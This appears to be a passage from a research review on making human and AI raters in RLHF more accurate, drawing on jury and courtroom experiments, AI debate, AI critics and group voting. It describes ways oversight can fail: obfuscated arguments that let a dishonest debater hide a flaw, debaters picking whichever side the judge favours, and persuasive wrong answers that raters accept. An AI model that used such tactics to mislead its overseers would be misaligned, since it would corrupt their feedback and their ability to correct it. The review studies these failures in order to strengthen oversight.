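The columns still differ in what a model would learn from the labels. Without a warning, a confident tone adds 0.4 to an answer's score. When raters subtract 0.4, tone has no net effect, and when they subtract 0.8, the model scores higher by hedging even when it is right. A warning of exactly the right strength would therefore stop training from rewarding confidence for its own sake, even though raters would be no better at recognising the right answer. Flexible correction gives little reason to expect raters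 to subtract the right amount by themselves. Developers would have to try several wordings of the warning on answers of known quality and measure how much tone still affects raters' choices.

An instruction that made raters more sensitive to correctness would improve accuracy more. If it raised the weight on correctness from 0.3 to 0.6 and left the effect of tone unchanged, the raters would be right 64% of the time.

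### Considering the opposite

Some instructions give people a procedure to follow, so they don't have to estimate how biased they are. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. People tend to find fault with studies that contradict their views. The researchers told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and told another to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking that question reduced the bias more than the instruction to be objective did.

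The same idea works against anchors. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked 60 car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price of 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. The average estimates for the two suggested prices differed by about 1,000 marks. When the experts first had to give reasons against the suggested price, the difference fell to about 350 marks. This fits the selective recall explanation of anchoring, since the prompt brings to mind facts that the anchor would otherwise keep them from recalling.

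These experiments measured how much people's prior opinions or an irrelevant number swayed them, not whether their judgements were accurate. A matching prompt for raters would be "Would you accept this reasoning if it led to the other answer?" The prompt seems most promising where raters favour answers that agree with them, as Chatbot Arena's voters did. It may do little for a rater who doesn't know the subject well enough to think of an objection. If it adds 30 seconds to a one-minute judgement, the same budget buys a third fewer labels.

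### Guidelines, checklists and training for raters

Developers already instruct raters in detail, but they usually check the results by measuring agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how OpenAI prepared raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also scored applicants' own answers to sensitive prompts. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic selected people who wrote well, expecting them to be better judges. It gives agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI and 63% for Anthropic.

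Raters' agreement with researchers is a good test of accuracy only on questions the researchers can answer correctly. Agreement between raters is even harder to interpret. If two raters make independent mistakes and are each right 86% of the time, they will agree on 76% of items. They would also agree on 76% of items if a persuasive style misled them so often that each was right only 14% of the time.

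Checklists have had less testing. Draws and colleagues (2021) proposed a 12-question checklist about cognitive biases in crowdsourcing, meant for the people who design rating tasks rather than for the raters. They applied it to an example task and to published research, where they found that biases were often likely and that researchers seldom considered them. They did not test whether the checklist improves accuracy or agreement.

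The most thorough experiments on training used a different kind of rating task. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people two short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid and asked which they preferred. Each move cost a point, a coin earned one point and reaching the goal earned 50. A person could judge a route by the points it collected, called its partial return, or by how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones, called its regret. A route that collects coins while heading away from the goal may have a higher partial return than the other route but also higher regret. Learning algorithms assume that people use one standard or the other, and they learn the wrong rewards if that assumption is false.

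The researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, and gave another ten no such training. Each person then compared 50 pairs of routes. Both kinds of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the standard they had learned. To test whether the data had also improved, the researchers trained a reward function on the choices and checked how well a vehicle that followed it would score under the true rules. Training in regret led to better results, but training in partial return led to worse ones, so raters can follow their instructions more closely and still produce worse training data. The apparent reason is that choices based on partial return can leave the true rewards ambiguous.

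In a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, people trained in partial return still followed it. People trained in regret did not, and they reported more difficulty concentrating. Even so, the reward functions improved in both cases.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" didn't move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended, so developers should test a question's wording before relying on it.

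The groups in the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people each, and the significance tests compared individual choices, so a few unusual participants could have strongly affected the results. The participants also knew the scoring rules and could see everything that happened on the grid. They had to learn how to express a preference, whereas a rater facing a persuasive wrong answer first has to discover that it is wrong.

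## Opposing arguments, cross-examination and neutral experts

A rater who can't find the flaw in an answer might still recognise it once somebody points it out. In court, the opposing side points out flaws. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials. It also named three safeguards against any bad science that is still admitted: cross-examination, contrary evidence, and instructions on the burden of proof. Those instructions explain how sure jurors must be, not which study to believe, so jurors rely mostly on the opposing side to expose a study's flaws.

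Opponents want to win, so they object to sound evidence as well as unsound evidence. They improve verdicts only if jurors can tell good objections from bad ones.

### Cross-examination

Cross-examination can fail because the lawyer doesn't notice the flaw in the evidence. Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, asked 95 lawyers to prepare questions for a psychologist who had given an intelligence test. When the test had low reliability scores, the lawyers rated it lower but didn't write questions that would expose the problem. When the psychologist had known what result to expect, the lawyers didn't rate the test lower, though some wrote questions about the psychologist's expectation.

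Even good questions may not help jurors judge evidence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises the published version of this research, which includes an experiment with 192 mock jurors. Some heard a cross-examination that the researchers had written to expose the test's flaws. In one version, the psychologist admitted that her test could be invalid, because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. The questioning still didn't help the mock jurors judge the test's validity or reliability.

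Cross-examination worked better in Austin and Kovera's experiment, where the flaw was a missing control group. Students who heard extensive questions about the flaw rated the flawed study as less valid than the sound one, while students who heard the lawyer attack only the expert's credentials rated both studies highly. Some people notice a missing control group without help, so cross-examination may work best on flaws that are already easy to understand.

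Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, also found a benefit from cross-examination. They adapted the case about PCBs and cancer that Cooper's mock jurors had judged, and presented 192 students with two opposing experts. One described a sound experiment on rats, and the other described an experiment with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials and fees. For half of the students, a lawyer also questioned the weaker expert about the flaws in his research, and these students were more confident in the verdict that the better study supported. The two groups' raw averages differed by only about one point on a 22-point scale.

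But nobody questioned the stronger expert about his research. A student could have reached the right verdict without understanding either study, just by believing the expert whose study nobody had criticized. In a real trial, the opposing lawyer would probably have attacked the sound study too.

Unfounded attacks can reduce an expert's credibility. Austin describes an experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) in which a lawyer opened the cross-examination with a question that attacked the witness's reputation. An expert lost credibility after admitting the accusation, after denying it, and even when the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The tactic didn't reduce the alleged victim's credibility. Austin suggests that people felt able to judge the alleged victim's testimony directly but relied on cues to judge the expert's.

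More substantive questions also reduce credibility. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) found that jurors at a county courthouse considered a forensic dentist less credible after he was questioned about the subjectivity of his interpretations and his exposure to irrelevant information that could bias them. To show that the questions made jurors more discerning, an experiment would also need an examiner who had worked without the biasing information.

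The most encouraging result comes from Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979), whose work Austin reviews. They varied whether the cross-examiner asked eyewitnesses leading questions, which suggest their own answer. Leading questions made mock jurors believe witnesses more when their identifications were accurate and less when they were inaccurate, but also made the jurors less confident that they could tell the difference. If raters react the same way, a developer who asked them whether an opponent's questions had helped could discard a procedure that worked.

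### Opposing experts

An opposing expert can explain a flaw at greater length than a lawyer's questions allow. Levett and Kovera tested whether this helps jurors recognise bad research by varying the quality of the first expert's study and the testimony of a second expert. Austin describes both experiments.

In the first experiment (2008), mock jurors considered a case of alleged child sexual abuse. Depending on the version they saw, the first expert's research was sound, lacked a control group or contained a confound. The second expert was absent, disagreed without discussing the first expert's methods, or criticised those methods directly. The second expert moved verdicts towards their own side by as much when the first expert's research was sound as when it was flawed. Criticising the methods didn't help jurors notice the flaws.

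The second experiment (2009) used a sexual harassment case and adults eligible for jury service. When the opposing expert discussed methods, people rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without, and its author as more competent. This greater sensitivity didn't carry over to verdicts. Having an opposing expert at all made people think less of the first expert and made them less inclined to find the defendant liable.

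In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera explains the general scepticism by arguing that when experts disagree, jurors infer that both are "hired guns" and that scientists have not reached a consensus. Either inference would lead jurors to discount both experts without examining what they said.

An opposing expert can also cancel the benefit of a good one. In an experiment by Cutler and Penrod (1995), an expert on eyewitness memory made jurors more sensitive to how well a witness could see. When a second expert stressed the limitations of research on eyewitness memory, the jurors lost this sensitivity and became more sceptical of the identification. Devenport and Cutler (2004) found that a second expert lowered people's opinion of psychology as a science.

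How a criticism is presented may matter as much as its content. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the opposing expert in Jones and Kovera (2015) succeeded when using a visual demonstration to take jurors through a study's flaws and show how they invalidated its conclusion. A critic of an AI answer could similarly highlight the faulty line and show what follows from correcting it.

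General scepticism would harm raters differently from jurors. A juror who doubts both experts can fall back on the other evidence and the burden of proof, but a rater who doubts two conflicting answers still has to choose one, and may have little to go on except tone, length and formatting.

### Experts appointed by the court

If jurors distrust opposing experts because each side pays its own, the judge could appoint a neutral expert. But jurors may then trust the expert for being neutral and examine the evidence less closely.

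In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. The expert either testified for the prosecution and answered lawyers' questions, or testified for the court and answered the judge's. Austin reports that deliberating jurors found the trial with the prosecution's expert more interesting and remembered more of what the expert had said. The jurors may have thought less carefully about the neutral expert's testimony because they assumed it was fair, but the contest between lawyers may also have been easier to remember. The experiment can't separate the effect of the expert's neutrality from that of the judge's questioning.

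Austin and Kovera compared neutral and partisan experts and found no difference in verdicts or in how well people judged the validity of the research. Only 71% of their participants noticed who had hired the expert, so the comparison was weak. These two experiments don't establish that neutrality itself persuades jurors, and they provide no evidence that it improves their judgement.

Kovera describes concurrent testimony, a procedure used in some Australian and Canadian courts, in which the two sides' experts first write a joint report on what they agree and disagree about. At the trial they testify together about the disagreements and question each other. Two AI models could likewise identify the one step on which their answers differ, so that a rater could spend the available time on it. This would save effort, but it would also hide any error that both models made.

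### The case for AI debate

AI debate applies the courtroom's division of labour to language models. A judge receives a question with two possible answers, and two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, quoting evidence and replying to each other. The judge then picks a winner or states a probability for each answer. Training rewards each debater according to how much the judge believes it.

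In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems to debate each other, on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose one debater falsely claims that a program handles every input. The opponent needs only one input that makes the program crash, and the judge can run the program on that input without understanding the code. The first debater might reply that the input breaks the program's rules, and the opponent can then quote the rules. Each reply narrows the dispute until it reaches something the judge can check. If a capable opponent can expose any falsehood in this way, training debaters to win should also favour honesty.

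This reasoning depends on the opponent being able to say where the flaw is. In an invented example, an argument has 20 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, because a separate calculation gives a different result, but can't tell which step is wrong. A guess would be right only 5% of the time. If each step looks 99% certain to the judge, the whole argument looks about 82% certain (0.99²⁰). The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call such cases obfuscated arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) have proposed a recursive form of debate to deal with them.

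Jury research also suggests that an opponent may identify the flaw correctly and still fail to convince the judge that it matters, as happened when the psychologist admitted the weakness of her own test.

### Debate before human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that debate can help people. They used the QuALITY reading questions from the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, but hid the story from the judges. The debaters, who had read it, could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software marked genuine quotations. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so each round revealed at most about 1.8% of a story.

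The comparison procedure was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn, so judges had access to the same amount of material per round in both procedures. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who gave the right answer 80% therefore gained from another round only if it raised that probability to about 83% or more.

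With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates were about a third shorter. In just over half of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides.

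Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the expert and found no difference between debate and consultancy. They interpret the two sets of results as evidence that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill, and two kinds of expert are too few to establish a trend. A 2026 experiment with 507 human judgements also found that debate helped and consultancy did not.

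These judges were much better prepared than ordinary raters. Most of the 19 participants had debated competitively, they served as both debaters and judges, and they learned the right answer after every session. They also had almost no prior opinions, because the stories were fictional. In 91% of debates, the judge's starting confidence was between 45% and 55%.

The hidden text also helps the honest debater, who can settle arguments by quoting it because the judge knows the quotations are genuine. A rater who can't solve a physics problem lacks knowledge that no quotation can supply. The participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues were in that position, and seeing arguments on both sides made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than seeing the model's reasoning did.

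Consultancy is also a deliberate worst-case stand-in for RLHF. Michael and colleagues note that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half of the time and isn't assigned falsehoods to defend. The 10-point advantage therefore doesn't measure the gain from adding debate to ordinary feedback collection.

### Debate before AI judges

Researchers can run far more debates when a language model is the judge, but the results depend on that model's weaknesses. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early work. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates without full access to the text may not be enough to improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised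 to persuade. Kenton and colleagues (2024) reported similar results, and also let debaters choose which answer to defend.

Those two studies from 2024 chose among the outputs of existing models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters, which is a closer test of what would happen in RLHF. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on people's judgements of debates and consultancies, so it worked much like a reward model. Without that further training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half of the time. It must therefore have accepted at least 44% of their wrong answers.

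The debater was a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, which earned reward when the judge became more confident in its side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points after this training, but training the model to persuade as a lone consultant produced no such gain. Neither kind of training rewarded the model for matching an answer key.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested "double consultancy", in which the judge saw a case for each answer side by side, without rebuttals. This closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate, so much of debate's benefit seems to come from hearing a case for each answer, with rebuttal adding less. This is encouraging for pairwise comparison, which has the same structure when two answers disagree. However, debate became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but double consultancy did not. The consultants had been trained only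 to win on their own, so training them to win side by side might give a different result.

Carro and colleagues examined what debaters believe, since a model assigned to the wrong answer isn't lying if it thinks the answer is right. They asked four language models 300 moral and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. Claude 3.5 Haiku then judged debates between the models. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated arguments against the debater's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

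The first of these results fits the idea that lying is hard, but it may also have arisen because the judge shares many of the debaters' moral views and would favour those views whoever defended them. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate led to the truth. An advantage for sincere arguments will also favour any falsehood that a model sincerely believes.

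Carro and colleagues also found that speaking second was a significant advantage when debaters took turns. The second debater can respond to everything the first has said and gives the final speech, which goes unanswered. Having both sides write each round simultaneously removes this advantage.

When Carro and colleagues described the judge to a model before it chose a side, the model tended to pick the side the judge would like, even when that side conflicted with its own view. If developers let models choose their positions, two debaters might both argue for the answer the rater seems likely to prefer, and neither would argue for the unpopular one.

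### AI critics and assistants

A developer can also give the rater an AI assistant that is meant to be neutral. Some assistants, called critics, list possible errors in an answer, while others suggest answers or split the task into smaller parts. Like a court-appointed expert, an assistant can supply knowledge that the rater lacks, but the rater may also accept its mistakes.

A critic's value depends on how many real errors it finds and how many false ones it reports. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, AI checkers looked for missing steps in moral reasoning under three prompts. The table applies the checkers' measured rates to a hypothetical rater who chooses between a sound answer and one with a missing step. The rater believes every objection, and picks the sound answer 48% of the time when the critic objects to both answers or to neither.

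| Prompt for the critic | Flags the flawed answer | Flags the sound answer | Rater picks the sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | 48% |
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 54% |
| Describes the kinds of error | 79% | 20% | 79% |
| Focuses on omissions | 90% | 50% | 69% |

The critic that finds the most errors also objects to half of the sound answers, so it is not the most useful one. A developer who rewarded a critic only for finding errors would make it more likely to raise such false objections. Kovera describes a similar tendency in human experts, who evaluate evidence in favour of the side that hired them.

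AI assistants that suggest answers can make raters worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception and reviewing an AI agent's plans. Some worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. Another group used Gemini, which divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The table shows how often a majority or plurality of three people was right. The figures for questions the AI got right are calculated from the published results.

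| Assistance | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

People with an assistant corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. A developer would miss this by looking only at the last column, which shows little difference. Judgements about these errors matter most if the assistant resembles the model in training, because a rater who repeats the model's mistakes can't teach it to avoid them. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

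Showing people alternatives didn't stop them from deferring to Sonnet. Its three answers appeared in random order and without its confidence, so people couldn't have been following its ranking. Yet when its preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of values. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or people may have found that answer tempting for the same reasons Sonnet ranked it first.

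Gemini was supposed to leave uncertain parts blank for people to fill in, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. People therefore mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own, which makes them more likely to anchor on those answers.

The effects varied widely between tasks. Both assistants raised raters' accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. Sonnet's suggestions lowered raters' accuracy by 26 points on a test of factual accuracy, and neither assistant could search the web. People recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans for an AI agent when working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's. Developers would need to test an assistant on each type of task and report separately how often raters catch its errors.

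### When an opponent would help raters

Ordinary feedback collection resembles a trial with one advocate, since the two answers a rater compares may share a mistake and neither includes criticism of the other. Adding an opponent could help, but the experiments suggest it would help only under fairly demanding conditions.

An opponent can expose a flaw in an answer only if it can find the flaw. A copy of the model that wrote the answer may miss the same flaws, and even skilled human debaters missed important evidence in nearly half of the debates that judges got wrong. Before involving raters, a developer can test the opponent by planting known errors in answers and counting how many it identifies.

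The rater must then be able to check the objection in the time available. A rater can check a genuine quotation, a failing test or a dead citation, but may not be able to check an objection that two measurements were not comparable, since jurors often failed to appreciate such flaws even after an expert had explained them. Debate therefore looks more promising for code and questions about documents than for judgements of research design.

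Unfounded objections must also fail to persuade raters. Allowing a reply may not be enough, because Kassin's mock jurors rated experts lower even after a denial. Where software can test objections, the developer could remove those that fail before the rater sees them. Otherwise, the developer should measure how often raters abandon a right answer after an unfounded objection. That requires testing every combination of right and wrong answers with sound and unfounded objections, which Salerno's experiment did not do. The two sides should also write at the same time, so that neither gets the last word.

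Adding an opponent also raises the cost of labelling. Sessions in the experiment by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, while a pair of replies in HelpSteer3-Preference contains roughly 600. Adding a debate of that length to each pair would nearly triple the reading, so if labelling time rises in proportion to reading, the same budget would buy a little over a third as many labels. Developers could reserve debates for pairs where the answers disagree and an objection can be checked, and spend the rest of the budget on ordinary comparisons.

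## Group deliberation and voting

At the end of a trial, the jurors discuss the case and vote, so a juror who believed a misleading witness may have to answer eleven people who didn't. Developers can also combine raters' judgements, by counting their votes or having them talk to each other. How much this helps depends largely on whether the raters make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote corrects

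Suppose five raters judge a pair of answers independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the worse answer sounds more expert and raters favor expert-sounding answers, each rater's chance of choosing correctly might fall to 40%. The same calculation then gives a correct majority only 32% of the time. Adding raters therefore reduces random error but makes the majority more likely to repeat an error that most raters share.

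Real datasets probably contain both ordinary pairs and misleading ones. In this invented example, the two kinds are equally common, and each rater is right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs and 40% of the time on misleading ones.

| Raters per pair | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 25 | over 99% | 15% | 58% |

A majority vote of 25 raters is slightly less accurate than a single rater, because adding raters improves accuracy only a little on the ordinary pairs and keeps lowering it on the misleading ones. A developer who knew only that raters were right 60% of the time on average would expect the vote to be right 85% of the time.

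Voting also changes what a reward model learns. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, a reward model trained on their individual votes will score A about 0.41 points above B on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the developer first reduces each group of five to its majority choice, A wins 68% of the time and the gap grows to 0.77. The gap grows whether or not A is the better answer, so if raters share a mild preference for confident wording, the model would reward that wording nearly twice as much. Training on the individual votes avoids this increase.

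### When groups enlarge a bias

Jurors talk before they vote, and this discussion might correct an error they share. In *Bias in Judgment* (1996), Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer looked for experiments that compared the biases of groups and individuals, and found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases. Discussion increased bias somewhat more often than it reduced it, but there was no general pattern, and experiments on the same bias sometimes had conflicting results.

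They then used a model of group decisions to work out what should happen. If we know what share of individual jurors would convict, we can calculate how often a jury will start with each possible split. A decision rule gives the chance that a jury with that split ends up convicting. Combining the two gives the juries' conviction rate:

P(jury convicts) = sum over all splits of P(split) × P(jury convicts, given that split)

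Under a simple majority rule, the last term is 1 if more than half of the jurors initially favour conviction, and 0 otherwise. Many real groups roughly follow this rule when nobody can prove which answer is right.

Suppose jurors read a hostile news story that they should ignore, and it raises the share of individual jurors who would convict by 10 points. The table shows the results under majority rule for juries of 11, which cannot tie.

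| | Convict without the story | Convict with the story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close case, individual jurors | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Close case, juries | 36.7% | 63.3% | 26.6 points |
| Weak case, individual jurors | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Weak case, juries | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3 points |

Under a majority rule, the same bias among individuals more than doubles in a close case and almost vanishes in a weak one. This may explain why Kaplan and Miller (1978) found that discussion made mock jurors fairer. In their experiment, an obnoxious defence lawyer made the defendant seem guiltier until the jurors deliberated. Kaplan and Miller had made the case against the defendant either strong or weak, and Kerr and colleagues show that a majority rule would then shrink the bias even if nobody reasoned any better. Kaplan and Miller themselves thought that discussion had turned attention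 to the evidence.

When raters can't tell which answer is right, their votes split fairly evenly. These close cases are the worrying ones, because a small shared preference for tone or format can decide the majority in many of them.

The model's prediction differs when people overlook something they should use. If a flaw in a study doesn't affect individual jurors' verdicts, juries that hear the flawed study start with the same splits as juries that hear a sound one, and they reach the same verdicts unless the flaw changes the discussion. Pooling the votes of raters who can't recognise a confound will therefore not make the panel sensitive to it.

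### When one person can convince the rest

Discussion has an advantage over voting when a member can prove that an answer is correct. If one person in a group solves a maths puzzle and shows the others why the solution works, the group can get it right even though most members had it wrong. Suppose each of five people has a 40% chance of finding the answer and anyone who finds it convinces the rest. The group succeeds 92% of the time, compared with 32% for a majority vote.

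The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out what this requires. The members must agree on how to judge an answer and have enough information to find the right one. A member who has the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it, and the others must be able to recognise that it is right. Discussion among raters should therefore work best on the kinds of dispute that suit debate, such as whether a cited article exists.

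A group can also adopt a wrong answer because it seems obviously right. In an experiment that Kerr and colleagues review, Tindale and colleagues (1990) studied the mistake of thinking that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, such as thinking that wind and rain tomorrow are more likely than rain. People answered individually and then in groups of four.

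| Members who avoided the mistake alone | Groups that avoided it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0 | 10% |

Most groups reached the wrong answer even when three of their four members had initially been right. A persuasive AI answer might mislead a group of raters in a similar way, because the mistaken members can repeat its arguments.

Irrelevant information can also influence which side wins a deliberation. In an experiment by MacCoun (1990), the defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual mock jurors and by 18 among four-person juries. Evenly divided criminal juries usually lean towards acquittal. In this experiment, all four of the evenly divided juries with an attractive defendant acquitted, compared with three of the ten with an unattractive one. The samples are tiny, but jurors seem to have given the attractive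 defendant the benefit of the doubt more readily.

### Discussion and punitive damages

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) reports the largest experiment on jury discussion covered here. Over 3,000 adults eligible for jury service judged punitive damages cases, first alone and then in more than 500 mock juries. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favoured beforehand. Sunstein and his co-authors call this a severity shift. They attribute it to arguments for a higher award persuading people more than arguments for a lower one.

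Discussion also made the awards less predictable. A majority vote alone would even out the extremes by leaving a six-person jury near its middle member, so the discussion itself must have moved people. *Punitive Damages*, a later book on experiments with more than 600 mock juries, reports that juries, like individuals, agreed more about the defendant's conduct than about the award.

When people rated how severely the defendant should be punished, instead of naming a sum, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. The severity shift in dollars may therefore occur only on scales without an upper limit, but discussion can push judgements towards the extremes on other scales too. Raters who discuss a pair of responses might move from "slightly better" to "much better" without learning anything new. Developers who train on the strength of preferences should record it before raters discuss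 them.

### Voting and discussion after an AI debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on groups of people judging AI arguments. The paper reports five experiments, with 507 human judgements in total, on unfamiliar topics in science and technology.

Each participant first chose between two general statements about, for example, whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the wrong one. The participant then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it gave up on them as unworkable, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, writing at the same time and using at most 100 words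 a turn. The participant then chose again. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, individuals | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, individuals | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
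| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

After correction for multiple tests, the improvement was statistically significant only for individuals who read a debate and for the two kinds of vote. In another version, participants read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing.

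Debate probably helped more than consultancy, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. In the individual version, only 92 people read a debate and 80 talked to a consultant. The change in accuracy was 19 points higher for debate than for consultancy, with a standard error of about 9. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

The votes' 19-point gains overstate how much voting helped, because most of the improvement came from the debate. Nobody voted during the experiment; Carro and colleagues later assembled 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. After the debate, the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, only five points more than individuals in the single-judge experiment, and the two sets of people were not the same. Weighting votes by confidence improved the result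 by a net two groups out of 72.

Debate helped groups in which at least two of the three members had started with the wrong general belief, but these groups still chose the false statement more often than the true one. Their majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. Groups in which most members had started with the right belief reached 83%.

Discussion did not improve accuracy, although it raised average confidence from 66 to 71. Two to four participants talked for 3 to 10 minutes under a neutral coordinator, so each discussion took 6 to 40 minutes of their combined time. The raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* needed about one minute per item. Discussion would have to be much more effective to justify the extra time for ordinary preference data.

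These results may not carry over to harder tasks. The researchers wrote the true and false statements, and no specialists checked them. The questions required facts that people could have looked up if the rules had allowed it, rather than long chains of reasoning. The debaters also had to defend assigned positions and keep to the general belief that matched them. A debater on the false side might therefore have to argue that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, while its opponent could point to Concorde. A model that chose its own falsehoods could pick ones that are harder to refute.

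### Weighting votes by confidence

AISI's list of remedies includes giving more weight to raters who feel sure, and this experiment gives some reason to try it. After a debate, about 61% of the individual judgements in the pooled sample were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75.

If raters err independently, the ideal weight for a vote is the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right. Someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of 1.10. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the stronger rater outvotes two weaker raters who both disagree with the stronger one. A panel of these three would be right 75% of the time with weighted votes and 72% with equal votes.

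Giving a confident rater extra weight can make the panel less accurate if a persuasive answer produced the confidence. Suppose that rater is right only half the time. The weighted panel is then right 50% of the time, while equal votes would give 60%. In this example, the ten-point loss from misplaced confidence is larger than the three-point gain when the confidence is justified.

In consultancy, where participants heard only one side, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly. Ordinary feedback may produce similar misplaced confidence when both answers contain the same error and nobody points it out. Before weighting votes by confidence, a developer should therefore use items with known answers to check that more confident raters are still more accurate when the wrong answer is persuasive.

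### Panels of AI judges

Panels of language models would cost less than panels of people, but Carro and colleagues found that these panels needed more care. Even single AI judges benefited less reliably from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. A small Llama model was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% of the time when it came second.

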